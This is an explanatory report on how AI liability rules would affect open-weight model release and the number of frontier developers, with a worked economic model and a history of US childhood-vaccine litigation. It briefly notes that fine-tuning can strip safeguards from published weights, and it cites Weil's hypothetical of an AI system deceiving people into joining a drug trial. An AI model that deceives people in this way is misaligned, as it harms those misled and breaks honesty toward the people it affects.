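# How AI liability rules would affect open-weight release and the number of frontier developers

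## Liability, open weights and the firms at the frontier

AI liability rules determine who pays when an AI model causes harm. Most belong to tort law, which lets an injured person sue whoever wrongfully caused the injury and collect damages. A firm that expects to pay for harm may redesign its product, raise its price, buy insurance or leave the market. An AI developer can also choose how to release its model. Some developers keep the model on their own servers and sell access to it. Others publish its weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves, so that anyone can download and run it.

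### What tort law does

Damages compensate the victim and deter the kind of conduct that led to the injury. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) sets out the deterrence theory. A producer that must pay for harm will take the precautions that cost less than the damage they prevent. It would run a million-dollar test to prevent three million dollars of expected harm. If the test cost five million, the producer would do better to skip it and pay the damages, and on this theory society would be better off too. A regulator can impose safety requirements before a product goes on sale, whereas tort law acts afterwards, through lawsuits by people who have been harmed.

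How much a firm pays depends on the standard of liability. Under negligence, a developer is liable only for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care. If a model helped a thief break into a hospital's records, its developer might well be negligent if it had skipped the usual tests for hacking ability, but probably not if it had run the tests and acted on the results. Under strict liability, a developer is liable for the harm it causes however careful it was, so it would pay for the break-in in either case.

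Product liability applies to makers and sellers of defective products, and it mixes strict liability with negligence. In Sharkey's account, American courts first imposed strict liability for manufacturing defects, where an item departs from its intended design, such as a soda bottle that explodes because of a hairline fracture. Later plaintiffs challenged the design itself, or the lack of a warning. For those claims, most courts now weigh a design's benefits against its risks or consider whether the warning was reasonable, and both tests come close to negligence. A family claiming that a companion chatbot was defective in design because it had no age check, for example, would therefore usually not get the full benefit of strict liability.

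Joint and several liability and safe harbours also affect who pays and when. Under joint and several liability, any responsible party can be made to pay the whole loss and must then recover the others' shares from them. If a start-up carelessly fine-tuned a model (gave it further training) and then went bankrupt, the original developer could owe the victim the full amount even if it had been only slightly careless. Many American states have limited this rule. A safe harbour protects firms from some liability if they meet stated conditions. For example, a statute might bar negligence suits against any developer that had an outside laboratory test its model before release.

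### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A closed model stays on machines that its developer or a licensed host controls. Users send requests through a website or programming interface and never hold the weights. According to Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the developer can still monitor for suspicious use after launch, require proof of age or profession for some functions, cut off a customer, and retrain the model when a flaw turns up. Customers who fine-tune a closed model do so on the developer's system, and the developer can stop them. These controls can fail, and Ramakrishnan notes that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it examined.

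A developer loses these powers once it publishes a model's weights. A carmaker can recall cars with bad brakes, but a developer that finds a dangerous flaw in published weights can only post a corrected version and hope that people switch. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, write that such models "come with no undo button". The developer also has no log of what people do with their copies, so it may learn of misuse only from the news, or never learn of it.

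The developer also cannot prevent fine-tuning. Ramakrishnan writes that anyone with the weights and a little technical skill can train away a model's safeguards, and cites a cheap demonstration on one of Meta's Llama 2 models. Researchers are looking for safeguards that survive fine-tuning but have not yet found any. Özcan and colleagues point to evidence that well-meaning users also weaken a model's safety training by accident, and that standard tests often miss the change. Outsiders can often get much better performance from a model with a little fine-tuning or some added software, so the developer may not know at release everything the model can be made to do.

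The remaining loss is fee income. A closed developer collects a fee on each request and can set part of it aside for expected claims. A company that runs downloaded weights on its own machines pays for chips and electricity, but normally pays the developer nothing per use. Newer licences recover some of this income. According to Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, the licences for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark Open require firms that sell access to the model to make a separate agreement once they pass a threshold of 20 million dollars. Amazon released its Ergo model under a revenue-sharing licence. It is unclear whether these terms bring in much money, and Lambert (2026), in *Podcast #21*, treats the answer as crucial to whether they will last.

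Licences can also forbid certain uses, but forbidding a use is a weak substitute for controlling it. Lambert observes that courts have not tested most of these terms, and Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that Chinese military users adopted Meta's models despite an explicit ban. A licence may still give the developer something to cite in court, but it does not help the developer identify who is violating it.

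"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source", which traditionally implies that the training data and code are public too. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Developers can also choose an arrangement between open and closed, giving selected users fuller access. For example, Anthropic gave custodians of critical infrastructure access to a powerful recent model before the wider public.

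Publishing model weights has advantages besides price. Ramakrishnan lists benefits that closed access cannot easily match: outside researchers can inspect and alter a model's internals, and advanced capabilities do not stay with a few large companies. A liability rule that discouraged publication could reduce these benefits as well as the dangers.

### Who builds frontier models, and who publishes them

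Ramakrishnan says a handful of companies dominate the frontier, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The first three had the strongest publicly available models in late 2026, all of them closed. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that in October Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied for first place on the research group Epoch AI's capability index, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon not far behind. By early December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led a different index.

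Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open weights. The main publishers are Moonshot AI (Kimi), Zhipu, also called Z.ai (GLM), DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen) and MiniMax. The growing American group includes Meta, Nvidia, the start-ups Thinking Machines and Reflection AI, and Amazon, which surprised observers by releasing Ergo on December 1, 2026, months after closing its artificial general intelligence laboratory. The best-known European publisher is the French firm Mistral.

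OpenAI and Google publish the weights of some models but keep their best ones closed. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, and Google publishes the Gemma series. Publishers' motives differ. Lambert reads Nvidia's and Amazon's releases as attempts to make good models a cheap commodity, which helps companies that design chips and, in Amazon's case, rent out computing. Such a firm can profit from an open model without charging for it, while a start-up whose only product is the model has less other revenue to rely on.

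### How far open models lag

The gap between open and closed models indicates what a rule against open release would remove from circulation. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this gap in days. For each open model, he found the first publicly available closed model that had scored as high on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a composite of benchmark tests. On December 3, 2026, the leading closed model had 368 points and the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, so the lag was about three months. Ergo, the best American open model, had 323 points, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier, a lag of about six months.

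The lag grows every day until the next strong open release, and Kimi's was only 64 days when its weights came out on November 4. Raschka's earlier cases show no steady narrowing. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B came out 71 days behind in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 came out 130 days behind in January 2025. The lag also depends on the index used. When Kimi K3.1 Pro first appeared on Moonshot's own servers in October, Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that another Artificial Analysis score put it ahead of GPT-6 Astra and behind only Claude Opus 5.5. Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026.

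For liability, open-weight models' lag in abilities that can injure someone is more informative than their average lag across all abilities. Cybersecurity is the best-measured of these abilities. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis of October 2026, Barry estimated that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 performed about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AISI that summer, gives a lag of four to seven months for two other Chinese models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Both estimates predate the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, so the lag by December may have been shorter.

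Open-weight models half a year behind the frontier can still do damage. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page describes a test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. All these comparisons, however, use publicly available models. Raschka cautions that the closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, which would make the real gap longer.

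### The default law in the United States

Congress has passed no general statute on liability for AI models, and state laws so far cover only particular harms. Ramakrishnan argues that the common law of torts, which judges have developed case by case, applies where statutes do not. He considers ordinary negligence the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers, because it governs any activity that poses a foreseeable risk of injury. Negligence covers conduct that product liability may miss because there was no commercial sale, including a failure to guard weights against theft and many free releases of weights. A plaintiff could therefore argue that a developer was careless to publish its weights rather than offer access through a server.

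Ramakrishnan also thinks negligence is the right default, mainly because it allows for benefits that a developer creates but does not collect. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to rob a cryptocurrency wallet. A general rule of strict liability would hold the developer liable for the theft. He expects virtually every court to reject that result, and he thinks the prospect of such liability would discourage firms from offering useful abilities. Gabriel Weil, another legal scholar, favours strict liability, partly because under negligence a victim who proves that a developer skipped a safety test must still prove that the test would have prevented the injury, which is hard with a system as opaque as a modern model. Ramakrishnan answers that courts have often relaxed the proof of causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. That is true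 of asbestos and failure-to-warn cases, but no one yet knows whether judges will relax it as much in cases about models.

Open weights make causation harder to prove. If an attacker used a closed model, the developer may have logs of it. If the attacker ran a downloaded copy, the victim may never establish which model it was. Ramakrishnan concludes that the need to prove causation gives developers some incentive to choose the riskier form of release. Negligence law partly offsets this incentive, since a jury may find the choice itself negligent, and he argues that strict liability would not offset it in this way. Negligence law also gives only narrow protection against purely financial or emotional harm, so a person defrauded or tormented by a model may have no claim without physical injury.

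Courts have not settled how far a developer is liable for what other people do with its model. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal trial judge in Florida treated a chatbot as a product, but the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, and no state court has clearly resolved whether software in general is a product or a service. Courts have also disagreed about liability for components. The US Supreme Court held in a maritime case, *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries*, that a manufacturer could have to warn about asbestos parts that others added to its equipment, and Sharkey infers that a model developer may owe warnings or safeguards against fine-tuning it has reason to expect. California's highest court had earlier refused to hold a manufacturer liable on similar facts in *O'Neil v. Crane*, doubting that manufacturers could insure against the unknowable hazards of every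 other product that might be used with their own. Ramakrishnan rejects the view of some in the industry that the maker of a base model should never be liable for deliberate misuse, but he leaves the extent of the duty open. The law professor Ryan Calo, interviewed for Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* in August 2026, thought courts were unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if judges saw the technology as socially useful. At the time, OpenAI alone faced a dozen suits in which courts might answer some of these questions.

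A developer that publishes weights thus accepts a risk of uncertain size and gives up most of the means of reducing it later. Heavier liability might deter developers from releasing weights, and it might also leave fewer firms able or willing to build frontier models. One effect could occur without the other. A rule that large closed developers can easily absorb might still stop a start-up from publishing its weights, while sparing publishers from liability might do little to keep a struggling frontier firm in business.

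## How expected liability enters the decision to release a model

A developer deciding whether to release a model can weigh what it stands to gain against what it expects to pay. In a simple version that covers one year and one possible accident, it releases the model if

*G* > *C* + *F* + *p* × min(*D*, *A*)

*G* is the developer's own gain from the release. *C* is the cost of care, such as testing and safeguards. *F* is the legal and insurance cost the developer pays even in a year without an accident. The last term is the developer's expected liability, which is the probability of harm, *p*, times the smaller of the damage, *D*, and the firm's assets, *A*. Damage beyond the firm's assets adds nothing to this term because a court cannot collect money the firm does not have. The formula applies under strict liability when the victim always sues and wins. If victims sometimes lose, the developer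 would multiply the last term by their chance of winning.

### What moves each term

Liability law has little direct effect on what a developer gains from releasing a model. A closed developer gains mostly from fees, while an open publisher often gains through its other business, such as chip sales. Grants and tax credits can increase the gain from release.

Negligence law affects developers mainly through the cost of taking care, because a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing for the accidents that still happen. Under a test from the American judge Learned Hand, a defendant is careless if it skipped a precaution that cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. A safe harbour spares the firm from guessing how a jury would apply that test. In *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, Weil gives the example of a precaution that costs 900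 dollars and prevents 1,000 dollars of expected harm. The precaution is worth taking, but a firm that considers only its own costs will take it only if it is more than 90 per cent sure that a court would hold it liable for skipping it. Ramakrishnan adds that the threat of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating new risks and disclosing what they find.

Fixed costs matter most for products that earn little. The economist W. Kip Viscusi gives the example of Copper-7, an intrauterine contraceptive made by G. D. Searle. In one year, Searle spent $1.5 million successfully defending four lawsuits over the device, which had annual sales of $11 million. Searle discontinued it. An open-weight publisher that gains little from releasing a model could likewise decide against release, even if it never lost a case. Compulsory insurance would add to these costs, while letting judges dismiss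 weak claims early would reduce them.

Publishing a model's weights can raise or lower the developer's expected liability. Fine-tuning may make an accident more likely, but a victim who cannot trace the harm to a particular model is less likely to win. The decision to release therefore depends on the rules for proving causation and assigning responsibility for other people's misuse, as well as on the choice between negligence and strict liability.

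Caps on damages lower the amount a developer could owe. Punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation, raise it, as does joint and several liability when other firms that share the blame cannot pay. Insurance requirements increase the money a victim can collect, so they work like an increase in the developer's assets.

The developer of a closed model can recalculate its expected liability every year. Published weights cannot be recalled, so a developer deciding whether to release them has to count the risk from later years too.

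### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing 5 billion dollars of damage, so the expected harm is 5 million dollars a year. Assume strict liability, and leave out the costs of precautions and lawyers for now.

Three developers can each release a model that poses the same danger to the public. The first is a closed developer that could pay the full damage. It earns 500 million dollars a year from the model, far more than its expected liability of 5 million, so it releases the model. The second could also pay the full damage, but it would gain only 3 million a year by publishing the weights, so it withholds them. The third would also gain 3 million a year from publishing, but it has only 200 million dollars in assets. Because it can't lose more than that, its expected liability is only 0.2 million a year, and it publishes.

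| Developer (millions of dollars a year) | Gain | Expected payment at 1 in 1,000 | Expected payment at 1 in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, can pay in full | 500 | 5: releases | 100: releases |
| Open, can pay in full | 3 | 5: holds back | 100: holds back |
| Open, 200 million in assets | 3 | 0.2: releases | 4: holds back |

Now suppose that people who download the model get 50 million dollars a year of value from it, none of which the publisher can collect. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000, publication would bring total benefits of 53 million dollars and expected harm of 5 million, so strict liability costs society 48 million dollars a year by deterring the solvent publisher. If the chance is 1 in 50, expected harm is 100 million, and deterring the publisher prevents a net loss of 47 million.

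The solvent publisher stops publishing once the yearly risk passes about 1 in 1,700, even though publishing is worthwhile for society until the risk reaches about 1 in 94. Between those figures, strict liability blocks a release that would do more good than harm. The developer with few assets keeps publishing until the risk reaches about 1 in 67, so over a narrower range it releases a model that would do more harm than good. With assets below 150 million, it would publish even at 1 in 50. Researchers have looked for this kind of entry by thinly capitalised firms in hazardous industries.

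These results depend heavily on a probability that nobody can yet measure well. A developer, a regulator and a jury could all accept the formula and still disagree about whether the probability for a given model is closer to 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 50. The benefit and harm should also include only what the release adds. If equally capable weights are already online, releasing another set may help users and attackers very little.

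### Care and activity

Developers choose how carefully to do something and how much of it to do, and both choices affect risk. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell 1980) shows that the two liability rules affect these choices differently. Both rules give taxi drivers, for example, a reason to drive carefully, but careful drivers still hit a pedestrian now and then. Under negligence, they owe nothing for those accidents. Competition keeps fares down to the cost of running a taxi, so fares leave out the harm to pedestrians and people take too many rides. Under strict liability, drivers pay for every accident and raise their fares to match, which corrects the number of rides because some passengers decide that the trip is not worth the price.

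For an AI developer, care includes testing a model and screening its training data, while activity includes how many customers it serves and whether it publishes weights at all. Suppose the solvent publisher from the example, at the 1-in-1,000 risk level, could cut its risk by a quarter with extra screening that costs 1 million dollars a year. Expected harm would fall from 5 million to 3.75 million, which is more than the screening costs, so a court could find a developer careless for skipping it. Under negligence, the publisher pays for the screening, owes nothing for the remaining risk, and publishes because it still comes out 2 million ahead. Under strict liability, it would still choose to screen if it published, but screening and expected damages would total 4.75 million, more than the 3 million it would gain from publishing, so it keeps the weights private.

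In this case negligence gives the better result, since users would have gained far more than the remaining harm. At the 1-in-50 level it gives the worse result, because the same screening leaves 75 million dollars of expected harm and the publisher, which isn't liable for any of it, still releases the model. Negligence law therefore does little to stop releases that are careful but still a bad idea.

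That conclusion assumes that courts treat publication as activity. If a jury could find the decision to publish negligent in itself, as Ramakrishnan thinks possible, negligence law would cover it. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, expects courts to be more limited in what they examine. When an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, a court will ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not normally whether the trip was worthwhile or a lighter car would have done. Weil predicts that courts will likewise check whether an AI company used established safety practices, and will not consider whether it should have built that kind of system. In the *Efficiency* article he treats the choice between an SUV and a small car as a choice of "mode", distinct from both care and the number of trips, and argues that negligence regulates it poorly. Publishing a model when server access was available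 looks much like a choice of mode. But courts sometimes judge such choices, particularly where a statute or industry custom disfavours the riskier one. A model release is also a single documented business decision, which may be easier to examine than a family's choice of car.

Shavell (2018) notes that strict liability adds little when an activity is not dangerous if done with due care, because little risk remains to be reduced. It also adds less when the victim is a customer who understands the danger. In Shavell's restaurant example, diners who know the risk of food poisoning count it as part of the price of a meal, so they buy the right number of meals even under negligence. The case for strict liability is therefore strongest when the victims are bystanders, such as the patients of a hospital that an attacker hacks using a downloaded model.

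Victims can also reduce risk, and no rule in Shavell's model gives both sides the right incentives. Injurers and victims each choose the right amount of activity only if they bear the whole loss, and they cannot both do so. Hylton (2008), in *A Positive Theory of Strict Liability*, objects that the standard theory does not explain when the law should prefer to restrain injurers over victims. The answer will vary across AI attacks, because a hospital can install security updates, but the public can do very little about a pathogen designed with a model's help.

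### Benefits the developer cannot collect

Shavell's result also depends on someone paying for the benefit. Taxi passengers will pay a fare that includes the cost of accidents because they value their rides, but people who download free weights pay nothing. In the worked example, the publisher is 2 million dollars short of covering its expected liability, while its users get 50 million dollars of value. The release would go ahead if users paid the publisher 4 per cent of that value, but because the download is free, each user can leave it to others to pay.

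Strict liability can stop a useful release even when courts measure the harm perfectly, because the developer pays for the harm but receives only part of the benefit. This is the main economic reason Ramakrishnan prefers negligence. Closed developers also create value they do not collect, but the gap is usually a more serious problem for open publishers because they collect so little. Revenue-sharing licences may reduce this gap.

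Stein (2017) argues in *The Domain of Torts* that tort law already considers benefits, and that the rules a defendant faces depend on whether it sought a private or public benefit. This may help open publishers less than it seems to. For example, a chipmaker that publishes a model to sell more chips is seeking a private benefit, however much the public also gains.

Negligence is an imprecise remedy for the problem because it excuses a careful developer from paying for the remaining harm whether the benefit the developer fails to collect is 50 million dollars or nothing. The publisher of a voice-cloning model used mostly for fraud could get the same relief as the publisher of a widely used research tool, if both had taken the precautions a court expects.

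### Weil's case for strict liability

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Gabriel Weil (2024) argues that a developer puts outsiders at risk when it trains and releases a powerful model. If the developer does not have to pay when they are hurt, they are in effect helping to fund its business, which Weil calls a "poorly targeted implicit subsidy". If AI development has wider benefits, he argues, governments should reward those benefits directly with grants, tax credits or prizes, and still make developers pay for harm. He would accept shielding developers from some of the cost only if full liability would eliminate more outside benefit than risk and there were no more precise way to reward that benefit.

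The worked example shows the appeal of this argument. Suppose the government keeps strict liability and pays the solvent publisher 50 million dollars a year, the value that its users receive. The publisher now compares 53 million dollars with its expected liability. It publishes if the chance of harm is 1 in 1,000 and holds back if it is 1 in 50, and both decisions are right. If it were exempt from liability, it would publish in both cases.

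The grant would be hard to set because the government would have to estimate what free users gain without any sales figures. Legislators might also impose the liability without funding the grant. A grant could also backfire with a firm that cannot pay for the harm it causes. With a 1 in 50 chance of harm, the developer with 200 million in assets would compare a gain of 53 million with an expected payment of 4 million, and publish. Weil points out that Congress already spends billions on such subsidies, but that does not mean open-weight publishers receive money in proportion to the value they give away. His separation of harm from benefit is sound economics, but without the subsidy, strict liability will prevent some worthwhile open releases.

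Weil also thinks people exaggerate the damage to innovation. He argues that if AI is as valuable as its supporters expect, developers will still have very strong reasons to invest after paying for the harm. This is convincing for the closed developer in the example, which keeps $495 million of its $500 million, but not for a publisher whose model is valuable mainly to other people. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) says that developers and their customers largely capture the benefits of more capable AI. Even if that is true of the two groups together, a publisher cannot pay damages out of value that has gone to its users.

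He also argues that under strict liability, courts do not have to decide what reasonable care means in a field where experts disagree, and that developers have a reason to invent better safeguards because they must pay for every injury. Negligence requires only established safeguards. This difference matters a great deal for open weights because no established safeguard reliably survives fine-tuning, so a publisher could meet the usual standard of care and still leave most of the risk in place.

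Weil's proposals go beyond strict liability because, in a catastrophe, a company's assets would limit its liability to less than the damage. He told Filan (2024), in *28*, an episode of the AXRP podcast, that insurance policies tend to top out at around 10 billion dollars, which by Filan's rough calculation would cover about a thousand deaths. Weil gave the example of a company with a 50 per cent chance of making 100 billion dollars and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world, which he considers a good bet for the company but a bad one for everyone else. Ordinary damages cannot correct the company's incentives, because after the worst outcome there would be nobody to sue and no court to hear the case.

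His answer is to charge the developer for the risk of a catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals it. In the *Centerpiece* essay, he imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and deceives people into taking part. A hundred of them suffer 100,000 dollars of harm each, or 10 million in total. A jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing a trillion dollars, an expected harm of 2 billion. Each victim would receive 20 million dollars in punitive damages on top of compensation, so the developer would pay for the whole risk it took.

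The sum is right only if the smaller accident was almost certain to happen. If just one in ten equally risky deployments led to such a lawsuit, developers would on average pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk, and the award would have to be ten times larger. Weil recognises that the method works badly if smaller accidents are unlikely to precede catastrophes. American law is another obstacle, because courts normally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages and are reluctant to let such damages greatly exceed compensation. Estimating the risk of a catastrophe that did not happen would be harder still, although Weil replies that a regulator would have to make the same estimate earlier and with less evidence.

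Weil would add compulsory liability insurance that increased with a model's dangerous abilities. He has also helped to design a narrower Rhode Island bill on wrongful acts by AI systems. But he thinks even ideal liability rules would leave a gap for open weights. If a terrorist group built a bioweapon with a modified version of a model that Meta had published, Meta could plausibly be liable. But if Chinese laboratories learned from the same weights, the added competition led OpenAI to take less care, and OpenAI's next system hurt someone, no court would make Meta pay. Although Weil wants liability to be the main tool, he concludes that some direct regulation of open release may be justified.

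### What happened to research in American manufacturing

Sceptics of strict liability often appeal to history. *How Should AI Liability Work?* observes that innovative technologies very often have limited exposure to tort suits. That pattern could have several causes, and the best-known statistical study found a more complicated pattern.

Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, examined how manufacturers' liability costs related to their research. According to Brookings' *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies*, they compared what large American manufacturers in several industries paid for product liability insurance with what those firms spent on research and development from 1980 to 1984. Their regression analysis found that higher liability costs were associated with more research and more new products when those costs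 were low or moderate, but with less of both when they were very high.

For the average firm in the sample, liability costs raised the ratio of research spending to sales by 15 per cent. The link was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, which makes sense if firms were redesigning their products in response to lawsuits over defective design.

The figures do not prove that liability caused the extra research. In *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, Viscusi reports from his work with Moore that industries with rapid technological change or many patents also had high liability costs relative to sales. Firms that invent a lot may pay more for insurance because new products are risky or because courts distrust such products. Viscusi accepts that cause and effect are hard to separate, and notes that more research is not necessarily better, since customers may not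 value the added safety enough to cover its cost.

The study has been read in different ways. The Brookings article cites it as evidence against the idea that American liability law generally chills innovation. Viscusi emphasises the other end of the curve, where firms withdraw products or never introduce them. Both readings fit the results, so the effect on AI developers would depend on where they fall on the curve.

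Viscusi and Moore measured liability costs against sales. In the worked example, expected liability is 1 per cent of the closed developer's income, but more than one and a half times what the solvent publisher gains. The same rule and the same danger could therefore encourage the closed developer to do safety research and the publisher to withdraw. This comparison stretches the evidence, because the manufacturers in the study sold their products rather than giving them away. But it is consistent with the conditions under which the Brookings article predicts that liability will reduce innovation: exceptionally high damages, unpredictable courts and few affordable ways to make the product safer. The last condition fits open weights well until someone finds a safeguard that survives fine-tuning. Liability would make that safeguard more valuable, but a firm with only 3 million dollars a year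 at stake would have little money to look for it.

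## When producers leave: childhood vaccines and the 1986 compensation programme

American vaccine makers in the 1970s and 1980s were in much the same position as the solvent open-weight publisher in the worked example. They earned small and uncertain returns on a product that was worth a great deal to other people, and their expected liability was rising. The American Prospect (1991) estimated that childhood immunisation saved about 10 dollars for every dollar spent. Several makers left the market. In 1986 Congress replaced most lawsuits over childhood vaccines with a compensation fund, so we can compare the industry before and after the change.

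### The duty to warn

Until the late 1960s, a careful vaccine maker faced little risk of liability. The Institute of Medicine committee report *Vaccine Supply and Innovation* (National Research Council, 1985) describes the rule. A maker was strictly liable for a bad batch, but not for the side effects of an "unavoidably unsafe" product, one that nobody knew how to make harmless but that was still worth using. The standard example was rabies vaccine, which sometimes did serious damage but protected people from a dreadful death. The maker had to give a proper warning, but could normally give it to the doctor rather than the patient.

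This changed with three federal appeals court rulings on oral polio vaccine, which in very rare cases causes polio. In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), a 39-year-old man developed polio after taking the vaccine at a mass clinic. The package leaflet mentioned the risk to adults, but the pharmacist had not read it. The court held that where no doctor weighs the risk for each patient, the maker must make sure the warning reaches the patient.

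Wyeth had helped to set up that clinic. In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), it had only shipped an order of vaccine to the Texas health department, and experts testified that the child had probably caught a natural strain of the virus, but Wyeth lost again. The court presumed the parents would have acted on a warning, perhaps by asking for the older killed-virus vaccine first, although no American firm was then making it. *Givens v. Lederle* (1977) extended the duty to warn to a vaccine given by a private paediatrician.

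The opinion in *Reyes* argued, in part, that the manufacturer should pay because it could treat the rare injuries as a cost of doing business and spread that cost across all its customers through the price. The committee thought a sceptical lawyer could fairly conclude from these cases that manufacturers would "pay, one way or the other".

Insurers drew a similar conclusion in 1976, when the government planned to vaccinate the whole country against swine flu. The makers could not get insurance at a price they would accept, and they refused to carry the risk themselves. Congress made the federal government the defendant instead. Over 45 million people received the vaccine, and some developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The government paid without proof of fault if the illness began within ten weeks of the injection, and it contested nearly all other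 claims. By the end of 1983 it had paid more than 73 million dollars, or less than 2 dollars for each person vaccinated.

### The pertussis lawsuits

The next wave of suits concerned DTP, a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough). Its pertussis component often caused pain and fever. Parents alleged that it also caused permanent brain damage, and many more sued after a 1982 television documentary publicised the claim.

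By the spring of 1984, the four makers that answered the committee's survey had paid only 2 million dollars in settlements and about 1.8 million in legal costs over the previous decade. But they faced 166 suits over vaccines of all kinds, the average claim was for several million dollars, and people filed about 65 more suits in the following year. Vaxopedia's *About Those Lawsuits That Almost Put Vaccine Manufacturers out of Business* (2019) quotes an estimate that the DTP suits of 1984 sought 1.3 billion dollars, more than 20 times that year's sales at 2.80 dollars a dose. Plaintiffs rarely collect all they ask for, but even 5 per cent of that sum would have exceeded a year's sales.

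Two verdicts in 1984 made the risk harder to judge. An Idaho jury awarded $1.1 million to a child on the theory that Lederle could have sold a safer pertussis vaccine. A Kansas jury awarded $10 million, including $8 million in punitive damages, to a parent who had caught polio from a vaccinated child, though the Kansas Supreme Court later overturned that award. The committee worried that a few such verdicts could end production of a vaccine even if most juries sided with its maker. Many states also suspended the deadline for suing until a child grew up, so a firm could be sued over a single dose for some 20 years. Makers of light aircraft also faced claims over old products.

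Wyeth announced in June 1984 that it would stop selling pertussis vaccine, citing its liability exposure, the cost of litigation and the price of insurance. That month Connaught said it could not get affordable insurance and would fill only existing contracts. The CDC notice *Diphtheria-Tetanus-Pertussis Vaccine Shortage* recorded that Lederle was now the only company marketing DTP in the United States.

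Then some of Lederle's batches failed its tests. In December, federal officials told doctors to postpone the fourth and fifth doses so that infants could have the first three. The government had begun to stockpile childhood vaccines, but according to the National Research Council it had no DTP in reserve. In 1983 it had spent the stockpile money on vaccines with a single supplier, because DTP had three suppliers and its supply had seemed secure. An existing producer needed six to eight months to raise its output, and a new plant would have taken two to four years. The shortage eased in the spring of 1985, after Connaught found insurance and resumed sales.

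### How much of the price was liability

Lederle's list price for DTP reached 11.40 dollars a dose in 1986. Manning (1994), in *Changing Rules in Tort Law and the Market for Childhood Vaccines*, concluded that liability accounted for up to 90 per cent of the price of DTP. As Philipson, Sun and Goldman (2009) explain in *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA*, Manning compared changes in the price of DTP with changes in the price of DT, the same vaccine without the pertussis component. That component adds almost nothing to the cost of production, but it was the target of the lawsuits. The comparison removes the effect of anything that influenced both prices, such as inflation or distribution costs.

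The comparison can't separate the effect of liability from that of market power particular to DTP, because a firm that has just lost two competitors can raise its price even if nobody sues it. But later price cuts support Manning's interpretation. In November 1990, Lederle's president told a federal advisory commission that suits against DTP suppliers had fallen from 255 in 1986 to 50 in 1989, and might number fewer than 25 in 1990. According to the Pink Sheet, a trade newsletter, Lederle had cut its price four times over that period, to 5.41 dollars, and Connaught had cut its own by 59 per cent since 1987. Both companies attributed the cuts to the decline in litigation.

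If liability had made up 90 per cent of the 11.40-dollar price, the rest would have been about 1.14 dollars. Lederle was still charging far more than that in 1990. It had spent 48 million dollars on settlements in the previous three years, and 50 DTP claimants were still suing rather than using the new fund. The 90 per cent figure is best read as an upper limit, but the fall to 5.41 dollars suggests that fear of lawsuits had accounted for about half the 1986 price.

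Not every price fell. Merck's vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) had the same legal protection, but its price rose from $15.15 to $24.11 between 1986 and 1990. Merck's lawyer said the company had never added a specific charge for liability, so it had none to remove.

Higher prices also reduced vaccination. Manning (1996) estimated that by 1985 the change in liability had left about 1 million fewer children properly immunised against polio and the DTP diseases. Part of the price was in effect compulsory insurance against vaccine injury, and Manning found that this insurance left the families who bought it worse off than they would have been without producer liability. Other families probably lost too, because an unvaccinated child can infect others.

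### How the 1986 Act works

Under the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act, an injured person or their parent first files a petition in the US Court of Federal Claims against the federal health department, not the manufacturer. The deadline for an injury claim is three years from the first symptom. Special masters, officials who specialise in these cases, decide the claims without a jury.

The claimant doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. An official table lists the injuries associated with each vaccine and the period in which each should appear, such as a severe allergic reaction within four hours of a tetanus vaccine. If the injury matches the table, the court presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government shows another cause. The ten-week rule for swine flu vaccine worked similarly. For any other injury, the claimant has to prove causation. A successful claimant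 receives the cost of care, lost earnings and up to 250,000 dollars for pain and suffering. The fund also pays the claimant's lawyer, even if the claim fails, provided it was reasonable and made in good faith.

A levy on each dose pays for the awards. It began in January 1988 at 4.56 dollars for DTP and 6 cents for DT, so nearly all of the DTP charge was for the pertussis component. At first, buyers paid for manufacturers' liability as well as the levy. The Pink Sheet reported in 1988 that Lederle was still adding 2.62 dollars a dose for its own liability, and that its DTP prices had risen about 25 per cent since the end of 1987. Congress later set a flat rate of 75 cents for each disease that a vaccine prevents.

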